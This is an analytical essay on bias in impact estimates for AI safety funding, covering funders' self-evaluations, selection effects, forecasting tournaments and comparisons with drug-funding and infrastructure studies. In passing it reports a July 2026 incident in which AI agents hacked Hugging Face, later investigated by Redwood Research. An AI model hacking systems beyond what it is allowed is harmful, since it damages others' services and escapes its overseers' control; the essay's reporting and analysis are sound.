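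Publishing such a modest score is evidence that large funders don't release only good news. Prieto also listed the main weaknesses. The person who made a prediction usually scored it, and could settle ambiguous cases in their own favour. Many of the unscored predictions were waiting for staff to consider renewing the grant, so the scored ones weren't a random sample. If the grants awaiting renewal were going well, leaving out their predictions may even have made the record look worse.

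A more basic problem is that the predictions are about milestones, not impact. An AI safety group could hire everyone it planned to and still do research that helps nobody. One of Prieto's examples is a prediction that the funder has an 80% chance of wanting to renew a grant, an outcome that the funder's own staff can bring about.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) instead lists the organization's biggest wins. Alexander Berger, the CEO, includes the early funding of AI safety among them and uses MATS as an example. The first grant, $250,000 in 2019, went to what was then a student side project. Berger relies on MATS's own figure for the share of its alumni who work in the field, and mentions in a footnote that his wife works at MATS. Some early grants led to large organizations, but a list of wins can't show how well the average grant did. In the year the letter covers,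 spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million to $157 million.

Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the early bets on AI had "aged really well". He was sceptical of this work at first, which makes his praise more credible than a founder's would be. But he was partly judging a forecast about technology. Rapid progress in AI shows that Coefficient Giving was right to take the subject seriously, but its grants may still have done little to reduce the risk. The work of Redwood Research, an AI safety group that Coefficient Giving helped start, is more direct evidence of the grants' effect. OpenAI brought Redwood in to analyse an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and Berger said this kind of expertise wouldn't exist without philanthropy.

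### How much does a filter raise the average?

Suppose many grants each have a true value of 1, and a funder estimates each with an error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The errors cancel out, so the average estimate is 1. If the funder publishes only the estimates above 1, the overestimates remain and nothing offsets them. The general formula for the published average is:

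published mean = μ + σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − μ) / σ

μ is the true value, σ is the standard deviation of the error, and c is the cutoff for publication. φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and 1 − Φ(a) is the share of estimates above the cutoff. In this example, a is 0, the height is 0.399 and the share is 0.5. The published mean is therefore 1 + 0.399 / 0.5, or about 1.8, even though every published estimate is honest.

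| Error (standard deviation) | What the funder publishes | Share published | Published mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | A random half | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | Everything above 1 and half of the rest | 75% | 1.27 |
| 1 | Only estimates above 1 | 50% | 1.80 |
| 1 | Only estimates above 2 | 16% | 2.53 |
| 0.25 | Only estimates above 1 | 50% | 1.20 |
| 3 | Only estimates above 1 | 50% | 3.39 |

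The same filter inflates published estimates much more when the estimates are less precise. With an error of 0.25, which might be realistic for a programme with good data, it adds only 20%. Impact estimates in AI safety multiply several uncertain inputs, so it is more natural to express their error as a factor. If about two-thirds of estimates fall within a factor of 3 of the truth and the funder publishes only the overestimates, the median published estimate is 2.1 times too high. If two-thirds fall within a factor of 10 instead, the median is 4.7 times too high.

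Choosing grants by their estimated impact has the same effect, even if the funder publishes everything about the grants it makes. In 2026, Coefficient Giving reported that it expected its new grants to career programmes to create about $5,500 of social benefit per dollar. These grants covered many causes, not just AI safety, and the staff described the forecast as early and uncertain. They had received 474 applications, examined 111 more closely and chosen 28.

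If all 111 finalists had been equally good, with a true value of 1 and an error of 1, the 28 highest estimates would have averaged about 2.3. The real bias is probably smaller, because applicants differ in quality and the staff didn't choose by estimate alone. But some of the $5,500 probably comes from picking applications that the model overrated by chance. The funder could find out how much by estimating the benefits again from results, as GiveWell did for its vaccination grant.

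### Which reasons for withholding matter?

In the table above, publishing a random half of the results leaves the average unchanged. Withholding results can skew the average if the decision depends on the findings. Privacy and cost can therefore be harmless reasons to withhold results, but they can also skew the average if they apply more often to some findings than to others.

Sempere kept verdicts on individual grantees private partly because those who had failed had the most to fear from publication. Publishing only the favourable verdicts would have made the fund look better than it was, so he included the private ones in his totals. Readers can see that six grants fell short, though they can't check his judgement of a particular person.

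Keeping grants private can also make a funder look worse. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that it was very unfortunate that the fund's notable advocacy grants were private. If those grants did well, someone judging the fund's advocacy grants from public records would underrate them.

Cost is a plausible reason for a fund like this to publish little. *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* notes that even GiveWell began its retrospective reviews only in 2025. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund compared its average grant of about $40,000 with more than $5 million at GiveWell, and a review that is sensible for a $5 million grant may make no sense for a $40,000 one. In the argument over the video game, commenters suggested spending 2% or more of a fund's money on evaluation. For the Long-Term Future Fund, 2% would have come to about $700,000, or $850 per grant. That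 is too little to investigate each grant in much depth, but the fund could have spent $8,500 on each of a random tenth of its grants and used the results to get an unbiased estimate of the average for all of them.

The fund's early plan was less suitable for this purpose. One manager expected to review past grants when the same people applied for more money, because the review would then affect a decision. This is a sensible use of time, but people whose projects collapsed are probably less likely to apply again, so their grants would be reviewed less often.

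| What stayed unpublished | Reason | Did the findings play a part? |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere's verdicts on most grantees | To spare grantees | Partly, but his totals include the failures |
| Work commissioned by the Long-Term Future Fund | Managers were unhappy with the results | Unclear |
| Details of the fund's private grants | Privacy | Unclear; some may have done well |
| Coefficient Giving's investigations of MATS | None known | Unclear |
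| Scores for many of Coefficient Giving's predictions | Staff often wait until renewal | Possibly, in either direction |
| Longview's more detailed reports | Reserved for major donors | No sign of it |

None of these cases shows a funder hiding a result because it was bad. But outsiders can't rule this out for the commissioned work and the investigations of MATS, the two cases where someone is known to have investigated a funder's grants and published nothing.

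### Two funds close

In August 2026, EA Funds announced that the Long-Term Future Fund was closing. It called the fund "highly impactful" and gave the number and value of its grants, but no figures for what they had achieved. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of the departing managers explains that the managers had other work they considered more valuable. Some of the grants this manager was most excited about had also created legal or reputational risks for the fund's host organization.

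The managers didn't give the fund's name to a new team because they thought its record reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team should earn its own. That is fair to donors, but it leaves nobody clearly responsible for reviewing the 820 grants. The record still matters because several of the managers plan to keep making grants elsewhere. They are sending most of the remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a new platform started by Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers. Lightcone waived its 5% fee to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

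Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, after more than $3.5 million in grants. It has promised a final grant report later in 2026.

These were the two funds that Giving What We Can, a charity that recommends funds to donors, had relied on for reducing catastrophic risks. It had assessed Longview's fund in 2023 with access to private documents, including the reasoning behind some of the grants. An outsider can check a funder's work this way without the funder publishing it, but donors then have to trust the outsider. The charity's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the charity approached eight possible replacements in 2026 and found only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, that was available and ready for assessment.

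EA Funds has replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which has agreed to an assessment by Giving What We Can. It also plans to publish quarterly reports with impact assessments, starting before the end of 2026. The totals will include private grants, which would keep both embarrassing and sensitive grants in the average. The impact assessments in these reports will still be self-evaluations, and the early ones will cover grants that are too recent to have achieved much.

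### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Much future funding may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that Anthropic and OpenAI going public would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that a year, they would give $37 billion, compared with the $2 billion Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026.

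Moskovitz and Tuna may already have a connection of this kind. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a weak source because it is machine-written, reports that they moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in 2025. If so, they no longer profit personally when the shares rise, but the amount they can give away still depends on the company's value.

Owning shares could affect how a donor judges past grants. Suppose an Anthropic employee has funded a campaign to halt the training of more powerful models, and also research that makes such models more reliable. If the campaign succeeds, the employee's shares will probably lose value, while successful research could raise their value. When it is unclear what either grant achieved, the employee has a financial reason to rate the research more favorably. But someone who chose to work at Anthropic may always have believed that research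 is more useful than a halt, in which case they would judge the grants the same way without owning shares.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that such donors could shape the whole field without anyone giving instructions, because they share colleagues, sources of information, advisers and a financial interest. The post considers the objection that employees disagree with each other and that people at drug companies donate to critics of the drug industry, and replies that the donors only need to agree enough to shift the overall pattern of funding. Nobody knows yet whether they will. Once the money arrives, researchers could compare the grants of employees who kept their shares with those of employees who sold early. This comparison would only roughly separate financial interest from belief, because people who expect AI to keep advancing are also more likely to keep their shares. Transformer's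 *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that few employees have wanted to sell.

A separate problem is that some funding depends on the value of AI companies. Redwood had received a grant of about $36 million from Coefficient Giving before it investigated OpenAI's agents. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that if AI shares crash, the budget for checking AI companies will shrink just as the need for it grows. The budget could plausibly shrink for groups that rely on the new donors. Whether the need would grow depends on the cause of the crash, because there may be less to check if shares fall after AI stops improving. Coefficient Giving's wealth was mostly from Facebook, so Redwood's work on the OpenAI incident isn't an example of this problem.

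Berger told Smith that his organization was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to disclose relevant family ties, close friendships and financial interests. The legal team may then bring in an independent reviewer or take the staff member off the grant. The policy also restricts which shares staff can trade, but its public summary has no rule about the investments of the donors who fund the grants.

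## Do people committed to a cause estimate its value differently from outsiders?

People who think AI is dangerous, and that research or policy can make it safer, are the most likely to join the field and to estimate the value of its work. This selection alone can raise the published estimates a lot.

Suppose 100 people each estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Ninety say 1% and ten say 20%, so the average is 2.9%. Five of the ten then go to work in AI safety, along with one of the ninety. These six average 16.8%, nearly six times the average for the whole group, although nobody has changed their estimate. The difference doesn't show which average is closer to the truth. The ten may have studied AI more carefully than the ninety, or they may just have friends who worry about it.

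Whether people join AI safety work depends on more than how large they think the risk is. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone whatever people do has no more reason to join than someone who is sure it's harmless. Hazem combined the size of the risk with how far work can reduce it and how easily someone else could do the same job. People join when the combined value looks large, so those who join may overestimate several of the inputs at once, and the errors multiply.

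But insiders don't necessarily think well of each other's work. In the discussion under *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, one participant expected some people's safety work to do more harm than good, but noted that everyone seemed to disagree about whose. Selection is therefore a bigger problem for a donor comparing AI safety with malaria nets than for one choosing between two safety organizations.

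### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute measured the gap between insiders' and outsiders' predictions in a tournament with 169 participants, held from June to October 2022. Some were specialists in particular risks, such as AI or nuclear war. The others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics a year or two ahead.

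Participants made their own forecasts and then discussed them in teams, with prizes for explanations that helped others to be more accurate. The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the best long-range forecasts, so it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. Rose Hadshar and the institute later published the median forecasts for AI:

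| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI specialists thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Only 29 of them answered that question, and they weren't a random sample of people who work on AI. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of the experts (in all subjects) had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and one commenter suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.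 So some of the gap may come from who took part rather than from what AI specialists know.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that four months of discussion hardly changed participants' minds. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were. The paper's explanation is that people look for evidence to confirm their views, and do so more freely when they won't soon be proved wrong. If so, impact estimates in AI safety should be especially vulnerable to this bias, because nobody ever finds out what a year of research was worth.

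Sincere disagreement could produce much of the same pattern. Two people can expect the same test scores from AI in 2024 and still disagree about whether humans could control a system much cleverer than themselves. Sincere disagreement less easily explains why the worried participants misjudged other people's forecasts, but they may have known mostly people who agreed with them. A later debate, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, also barely changed either side's views.

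Outsiders have biases of their own, and some may have no considered opinion about the cause. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote that many of the others suspected recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Members of the public, whom the institute surveyed separately, had no stable view. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% when they answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. An institute employee thought the wording would matter less to the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already thought about the question.

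The institute also asked participants how they would spend money, which is closer to the value of safety work. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, and the largest share of 100 new researchers. The only exception was that, after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second when dividing $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. The superforecasters thought the risk from AI was far lower than the specialists did, but otherwise still gave it priority, perhaps because they thought work on it was short of money. But participants could only choose between existential risks, so their answers don't show whether they would have preferred AI safety to vaccinations.

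### Who predicted AI progress better?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
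| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists and the superforecasters both underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Anyone who had ignored the specialists because they were committed to the subject would have made worse predictions.

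The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts may expect fast progress in whatever they study, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' in AI but less accurate in climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

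More recent forecasts of AI show the same pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

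Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but Todd thought that someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. These leaders have a financial interest in making AI sound impressive, and they erred in that direction, but by less than people without such an interest.

Many experts also underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

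Todd has a stake in the answer because he co-founded 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI safety, and argued in 2025 that AI might match humans at most tasks by 2030. He also chose which predictions to score. But he included his own mistakes, such as his forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. His main conclusion also agrees with the institute's earlier check, which covered different forecasts.

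Some people who are very worried about AI made the opposite mistake and predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, included numerical predictions for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and concluded that progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted, which they later raised to about 75%. They could have reported a more flattering figure from the start, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse measure.

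Some skilled forecasters also think the risk is high. The 25% estimate from the forecasting group Samotsvety, which Hazem had misquoted, is far above the superforecasters' 2.13%, though the two may have defined catastrophe differently. A funder could therefore choose a sceptical or a worried outsider by hiring either a superforecaster from the tournament or Samotsvety.

### Why better forecasts of AI don't settle the value of safety work

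The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between how accurately participants answered short-term questions, such as those about AI's test scores, and how worried they were about extinction. Short-term accuracy therefore gives little guidance on whose estimates of the danger to trust.

Even a correct estimate of the risk says little about what a particular project achieves. Suppose a project costs $1 million, and count only the 8 billion people alive today. The cost per life saved depends on the risk and on the share of it that the project removes:

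| Share of the risk removed | If the risk is 3% | If the risk is 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $420 | $3,300 |
| 1 in 1 million | $4,200 | $33,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | $42,000 | $330,000 |

GiveWell's charities save a life for roughly $5,000. A donor who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of the risk could still prefer the project if it removes one part in 100,000 of that risk, while a donor who accepts the specialists' estimate should reject it if it removes only one part in 10 million. The two groups' disagreement about risk changes the estimated cost per life saved eightfold, but people can easily disagree a hundredfold about how much a project reduces the risk. The tournament's forecasts don't cover that reduction, and predicting test scores well is weak evidence of being able to estimate it.

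Fast AI progress can even lower the value of some safety work. If a course prepares people to do useful research after three years, and AI takes over most research after five, each student contributes two years of work instead of a whole career. The Center for AI Safety's models added up benefits over 60 years, although they discounted the later ones heavily. People who expect AI to advance quickly should worry more about the danger but place less value on programmes that take a long time to produce results.

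### What do advocates of a rival cause conclude?

ALLFED's staff are committed to a different cause, planning how to feed people after a catastrophe. David Denkenberger, one of its founders, and several co-authors published papers comparing AI safety with resilient foods, which people could still produce if something like a nuclear war blocked out the sun. They concluded that resilient foods were the better use of money. Olds, who works on reducing AI risk, reached the opposite conclusion in Impact List. Each favours the cause they work on, and at least one of them must be wrong about which cause should get the next dollar.

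The papers and Olds mostly agree about AI safety, and their main disagreement is about resilient foods. The papers' median estimate was that lowering existential risk by one in a million (a micro-doom) would cost $2.5 million once the world had spent $3 billion on AI safety. Olds's figure is $1.2 million. The difference is small for this field, and it doesn't suggest that ALLFED's side was trying to make AI safety look bad.

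| Estimate | Work | Cost of one micro-doom |
|---|---|---|
| Olds | AI safety | $1.2 million |
| Denkenberger and co-authors | AI safety, after $3 billion of spending | $2.5 million |
| Marie Buhl | A pilot project for producing food in a nuclear winter | $2.6 million |
| Olds's language model, starting from Buhl's figure | A donation to a resilient-food organization | About $8 million |
| The same | Similar work on preparing for catastrophes in general | About $16 million |

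Buhl made her estimate at Rethink Priorities, a research organization. Her central figure for the pilot project's cost per micro-doom is about the same as the figure for AI safety in ALLFED's own papers. But her 70% confidence interval runs from $22,000 to $27 million, which is compatible with nearly any ranking of the two causes. She spent about ten hours on the first version and another five to ten revising it after feedback from ALLFED, so the estimate wasn't wholly independent of the people it concerned.

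Other outsiders have judged ALLFED both more and less favorably. Sempere, who had put his own parameters into ALLFED's model, disagreed strongly with its assumptions about cost overruns and about how well ALLFED's plans would work in a catastrophe, but he still considered the case for an organization in this area relatively solid. CEARCH, a charity research group, estimated that policy work on the same problem was about 30 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, without counting effects on the distant future.

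One of the papers' authors discussed these figures with Olds, and nearly all the suggested corrections favored ALLFED, as with the creators who replied to the video ranking. The author thought even CEARCH was too pessimistic, because it considered a nuclear winter less likely than a volcanic one. The author also argued that ALLFED's next dollar should do more good than Buhl's project, since ALLFED had received little money and was now planning cheaper pilots. Olds's model had assumed it would do a third as much good.

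But some of these objections were good. The language model had marked down food pilots when estimating lives saved this century, because only policy work had a published estimate, and had marked down policy work when estimating effects on the distant future, because only the pilots had one. Both markdowns counted against ALLFED. The author also conceded that nuclear winter might matter for fewer years if advanced AI arrives soon, which would weaken the case for ALLFED.

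This exchange had an advocate on each side, and the ALLFED author found a flaw that Olds had apparently missed. Someone with no interest in either cause might not have read the model's reasoning closely enough to notice it.

### Critics who had applied for grants

Some of the strongest criticism of AI safety funders comes from people those funders turned down. The head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, argued in 2025 that grantmakers relied on intuition and gave too much to research and too little to political advocacy. Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund had all declined to fund his group, which had closed for lack of money. He wrote that he would return if funding became available, so he would benefit if donors took his advice.

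He was also well placed to make the complaint. He had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where judges scored each application against published criteria. He had also applied to the funders without success, so he had seen how they explained their decisions and had more reason to complain than someone they had supported.

Readers can check several of his claims themselves. He published the main rejection emails from Open Philanthropy and Longview, and neither contains a score or any other number. He also looked up the people who handle AI safety grants at five large funders and found none who had worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism. He sent all five funders a draft a week before publication and said their corrections hadn't changed his main point. When a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functioning fund in the world had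 formal criteria, he gave examples of foundations that do.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers did score applications, from −5 to +5, and approved those with an average above 2.9. He objected that this only turned a subjective judgement into a figure. One manager had once suggested to him that funders should compare projects by micro-dooms per dollar, but had since decided that such estimates were too hard to get right. He replied that a rough order of magnitude would still be useful.

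His evidence doesn't support his most convenient conclusion. He argued that if funders can't estimate the value of individual projects even roughly, they should fund every plausible project in the best category, which he said was advocacy. But emails without scores show only that the funders explained themselves poorly, not that advocacy does more good than research or that his group was better than the ones that got the money. Open Philanthropy praised his group's policy ideas in its email but doubted its political skills, and outsiders can't judge from what he published whether that was fair.

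He cited two other dissatisfied applicants. Apart Research, which was raising money at short notice, had written that Open Philanthropy's reviews lacked depth and gave it no chance to answer doubts. A senior director at the Brookings Institution had negotiated with Open Philanthropy for several weeks about an AI safety communications project, then was turned down without a detailed explanation. Both had reason to be annoyed, but they describe the same lack of explanation as the published emails. Organizations that still hope for a grant have reason not to complain publicly, so there may be more complaints than have been published.

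## How large is the effect of an author's interest where it has been measured?

Nobody has measured how much an author's interest changes estimates of AI safety impact, and there are too few estimates to do it. Suppose interested authors' figures are typically twice as high as other people's, and about two-thirds of the figures in each group fall within a factor of 3 of that group's typical value. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 40 estimates from each group, and the field has perhaps a dozen in total. Health economics has thousands of estimates, and forecasts of railway costs can be checked against the actual costs.

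### Who paid for the drug study?

Health economists usually express a treatment's value as its extra cost per *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) gained, compared with an existing treatment. A QALY is a year of life weighted by the patient's health, and a lower cost per QALY is better. QALYs and QARYs are unrelated units, but the calculations are similar because analysts combine a cost and an effect with assumptions about what happens for years afterwards.

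*Bias in published cost effectiveness studies* (Bell, Urbach and colleagues, 2006) collected 1,433 cost-effectiveness ratios from 494 studies published up to 2001. The median was $13,083 per quality-adjusted life year when a drug or device company had paid for at least part of the study, and $27,400 when the money came from elsewhere. Treatments therefore looked about twice as cost-effective in industry-funded studies.

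American analysts often treat $50,000 per QALY as the limit of good value. After adjusting for country, quality of methods and other factors, Bell and colleagues found that the odds of a cost-effectiveness ratio falling below this limit were 3.2 times as high when industry funded the study (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.7). If half of the ratios from other studies were below $50,000, about 76% of those from industry-funded studies would be.

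Xie and Zhou made a similar comparison in the *BMJ* in 2022, using 8,192 studies from a registry at Tufts University. According to *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, a critique of their paper, 78.7% of the 2,437 industry-sponsored studies had cost-effectiveness ratios below $50,000, compared with 65.4% of the rest. Before any adjustment, the odds of a ratio below $50,000 were about twice as high for industry-sponsored studies.

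These comparisons can't separate bias from companies choosing better products. Bell and colleagues pointed out that companies may never bring a poor-value treatment to market, in which case even an unbiased study would favour the products they do sell. Companies may also choose easier questions. *Industry-sponsored economic studies in oncology vs studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations* reviewed 150 cancer studies and found that the industry-sponsored ones tended to cover different technologies and were 2.56 times as likely to be cost-minimisation analyses, which compare only the costs of treatments, on the assumption that they work equally well.

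A different objection, from the critique of Xie and Zhou, is that academics may also build their models to reach a particular result. If so, the gap between the groups shows only how much more industry does this. Half of the ratios Bell and colleagues found were below $20,000, and companies had paid for fewer than a fifth of the studies, so sponsorship can't be the only reason the published figures look good.

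The gap persists in studies of drugs alone. *Industry sponsored bias in cost effectiveness analyses* (John-Baptiste and Bell, 2010) describes a review of studies that each assessed a single drug. About 95% of the 138 industry-sponsored analyses were favourable, compared with 50% of the others. Favourable results were also more common when an author worked for a consultancy, the closest parallel in this literature to a commissioned evaluation in AI safety.

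Statins, which lower cholesterol, provide a harder test because several companies sell competing versions. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* found that every company-sponsored study favoured the sponsor's statin, whether the alternative was a placebo or a competitor's product. The quality of the drugs can't fully explain this, because two statins can't each be better value than the other for the same patients at the same prices. But each company could have found a group of patients for whom its own drug was the better choice.

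### When both sides assess the same drug

Some governments ask manufacturers for a cost-effectiveness analysis before paying for a drug and have their own reviewers rework it. Both sides assess the same drug for the same use, so differences between their results can't come from the choice of product.

*Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* covers 73 uses of cancer drugs in Canada. The reviewers gave a low and a high estimate for each. *Appraisals by Health Technology Assessment Agencies of Economic Evaluations* compares manufacturers' and reviewers' estimates of the QALYs that cancer treatments would add.

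| Average | Manufacturers | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per QALY, Canada | $134,241 | $166,382 to $365,018 |
| QALYs gained per patient, Canada | 1.30 | 0.78 |
| QALYs gained per patient, UK | 1.17 | 0.68 |

The manufacturers' average cost per QALY was 19% below the reviewers' low estimate and 63% below their high one. The manufacturer's figure was lower than the reviewers' low estimate in 52 of the 73 cases and higher in 14. The average QALYs imply that reviewers cut the expected benefit by about 40%, though the two sides' averages don't cover exactly the same drugs. The paper gives an average change of about 60%.

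This is much better evidence that interest affects estimates than the comparisons of published studies, but it doesn't show that the reviewers were right. They work for public health systems that want lower prices, so they have a reason to be strict. Manufacturers who expect strict reviewers also have a reason to start with an optimistic figure. The gap could therefore include some bias on each side.

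### Forecasts for large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, can check forecasts against outcomes more easily than the health economists can, because a finished railway has a known cost and number of passengers. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a study of 44 urban rail projects. On average, they cost 45% more than forecast and carried half the passengers forecast. A line with both of these average results would cost 2.9 times as much per passenger as forecast. Flyvbjerg's *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2005) reports the same problem with dams, power plants, museums and computer systems.

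Honest mistakes should go in both directions, and planners should make fewer of them as their data and methods improve. In a study of 258 transport projects, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that cost overruns had become neither rarer nor smaller over 70 years. *Does Infrastructure Investment Lead to Economic Growth or Economic Fragility?* (2016) quotes their conclusion that the underestimates were "best explained by strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying".

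Flyvbjerg's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) distinguishes optimism from lying, or strategic misrepresentation. Optimistic planners deceive themselves, sincerely expecting things to go better than experience suggests. Promoters who misrepresent strategically give a low cost on purpose because it is easier to approve. Psychologists tend to prefer optimism as the explanation and economists misrepresentation, but the forecast is equally wrong in both cases.

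Flyvbjerg's evidence for deliberate misstatement comes partly from asking people. According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), forecasters who explained why their forecasts had been wrong didn't mention optimism as a main cause, though Flyvbjerg acknowledges that they may not have been aware of their own optimism. In two other studies, one British and one American, forecasters and managers talked about deliberate misstatement. Their accounts are good evidence that it happens, because people have little reason to invent something so embarrassing, but a few interviews can't show how often.

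The rail figures also have no comparison group of forecasts by people with nothing to gain. Some of the error could come from choosing projects by their forecasts, as happens when funders choose grants by their estimated impact. Suppose a government is considering ten lines that would cost the same, and its planners' estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 20%. If it builds the line with the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about 31% too low on average, and the line will cost about 45% more than forecast. Selection probably explains less than this in practice, because governments don't choose between ten identical lines on cost alone, but the whole 45% can't be treated as the effect of the promoters' interest.

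### Giving many teams the same data

Researchers can remove the choice of project or product by giving everyone the same data and the same question. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) did this in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, where they asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Every researcher who finished became a co-author regardless of their results, so the experiment tested the effect of people's views without a financial or career incentive to reach a particular answer.

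The teams reached 89 conclusions, because some gave separate ones for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and judged in 12 that the data couldn't test it. The researchers' earlier attitudes to immigration didn't predict their results. All the measured characteristics of the researchers, including their expertise, explained at most 1.2% of the variation in the estimates, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

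Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses rather than one, because they could choose between six kinds of policy and different measures of immigration. Most of the estimates were also close to zero, and much of the variation was between different estimates by the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, attributed 11.2% of the total variation to differences between teams. A team's views can explain only those differences, so the 1.2% could be about a tenth of the variation that views could explain, which is still small but less negligible than it first looks.

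Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the results and argued that the original method could have hidden an effect of ideology. That method compared teams after adjusting for their statistical choices. If researchers' views affect their results through those choices, the adjustment removes the effect being tested for. Comparing only AI safety estimates that use the same parameters would likewise hide any motivated choice of parameters.

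The 71 teams that had numerical results were divided by their members' views on immigration law. A positive estimate means that immigration increases support for social policies. Other participants had scored each team's method without seeing its results.

| Teams | Number | Average estimate | Average score for method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour looser immigration laws | 31 | 0.014 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 0.35 |
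| Favour tougher immigration laws | 9 | −0.019 | 0.03 |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is only 0.033. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, skills and experience, it grew to 0.085, about two-thirds of the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of all the estimates. Five choices, including how to measure immigration and which countries to include, explained 68% of this difference. No single choice mattered much, but teams at each extreme used combinations that tended to give the results one would expect from their views.

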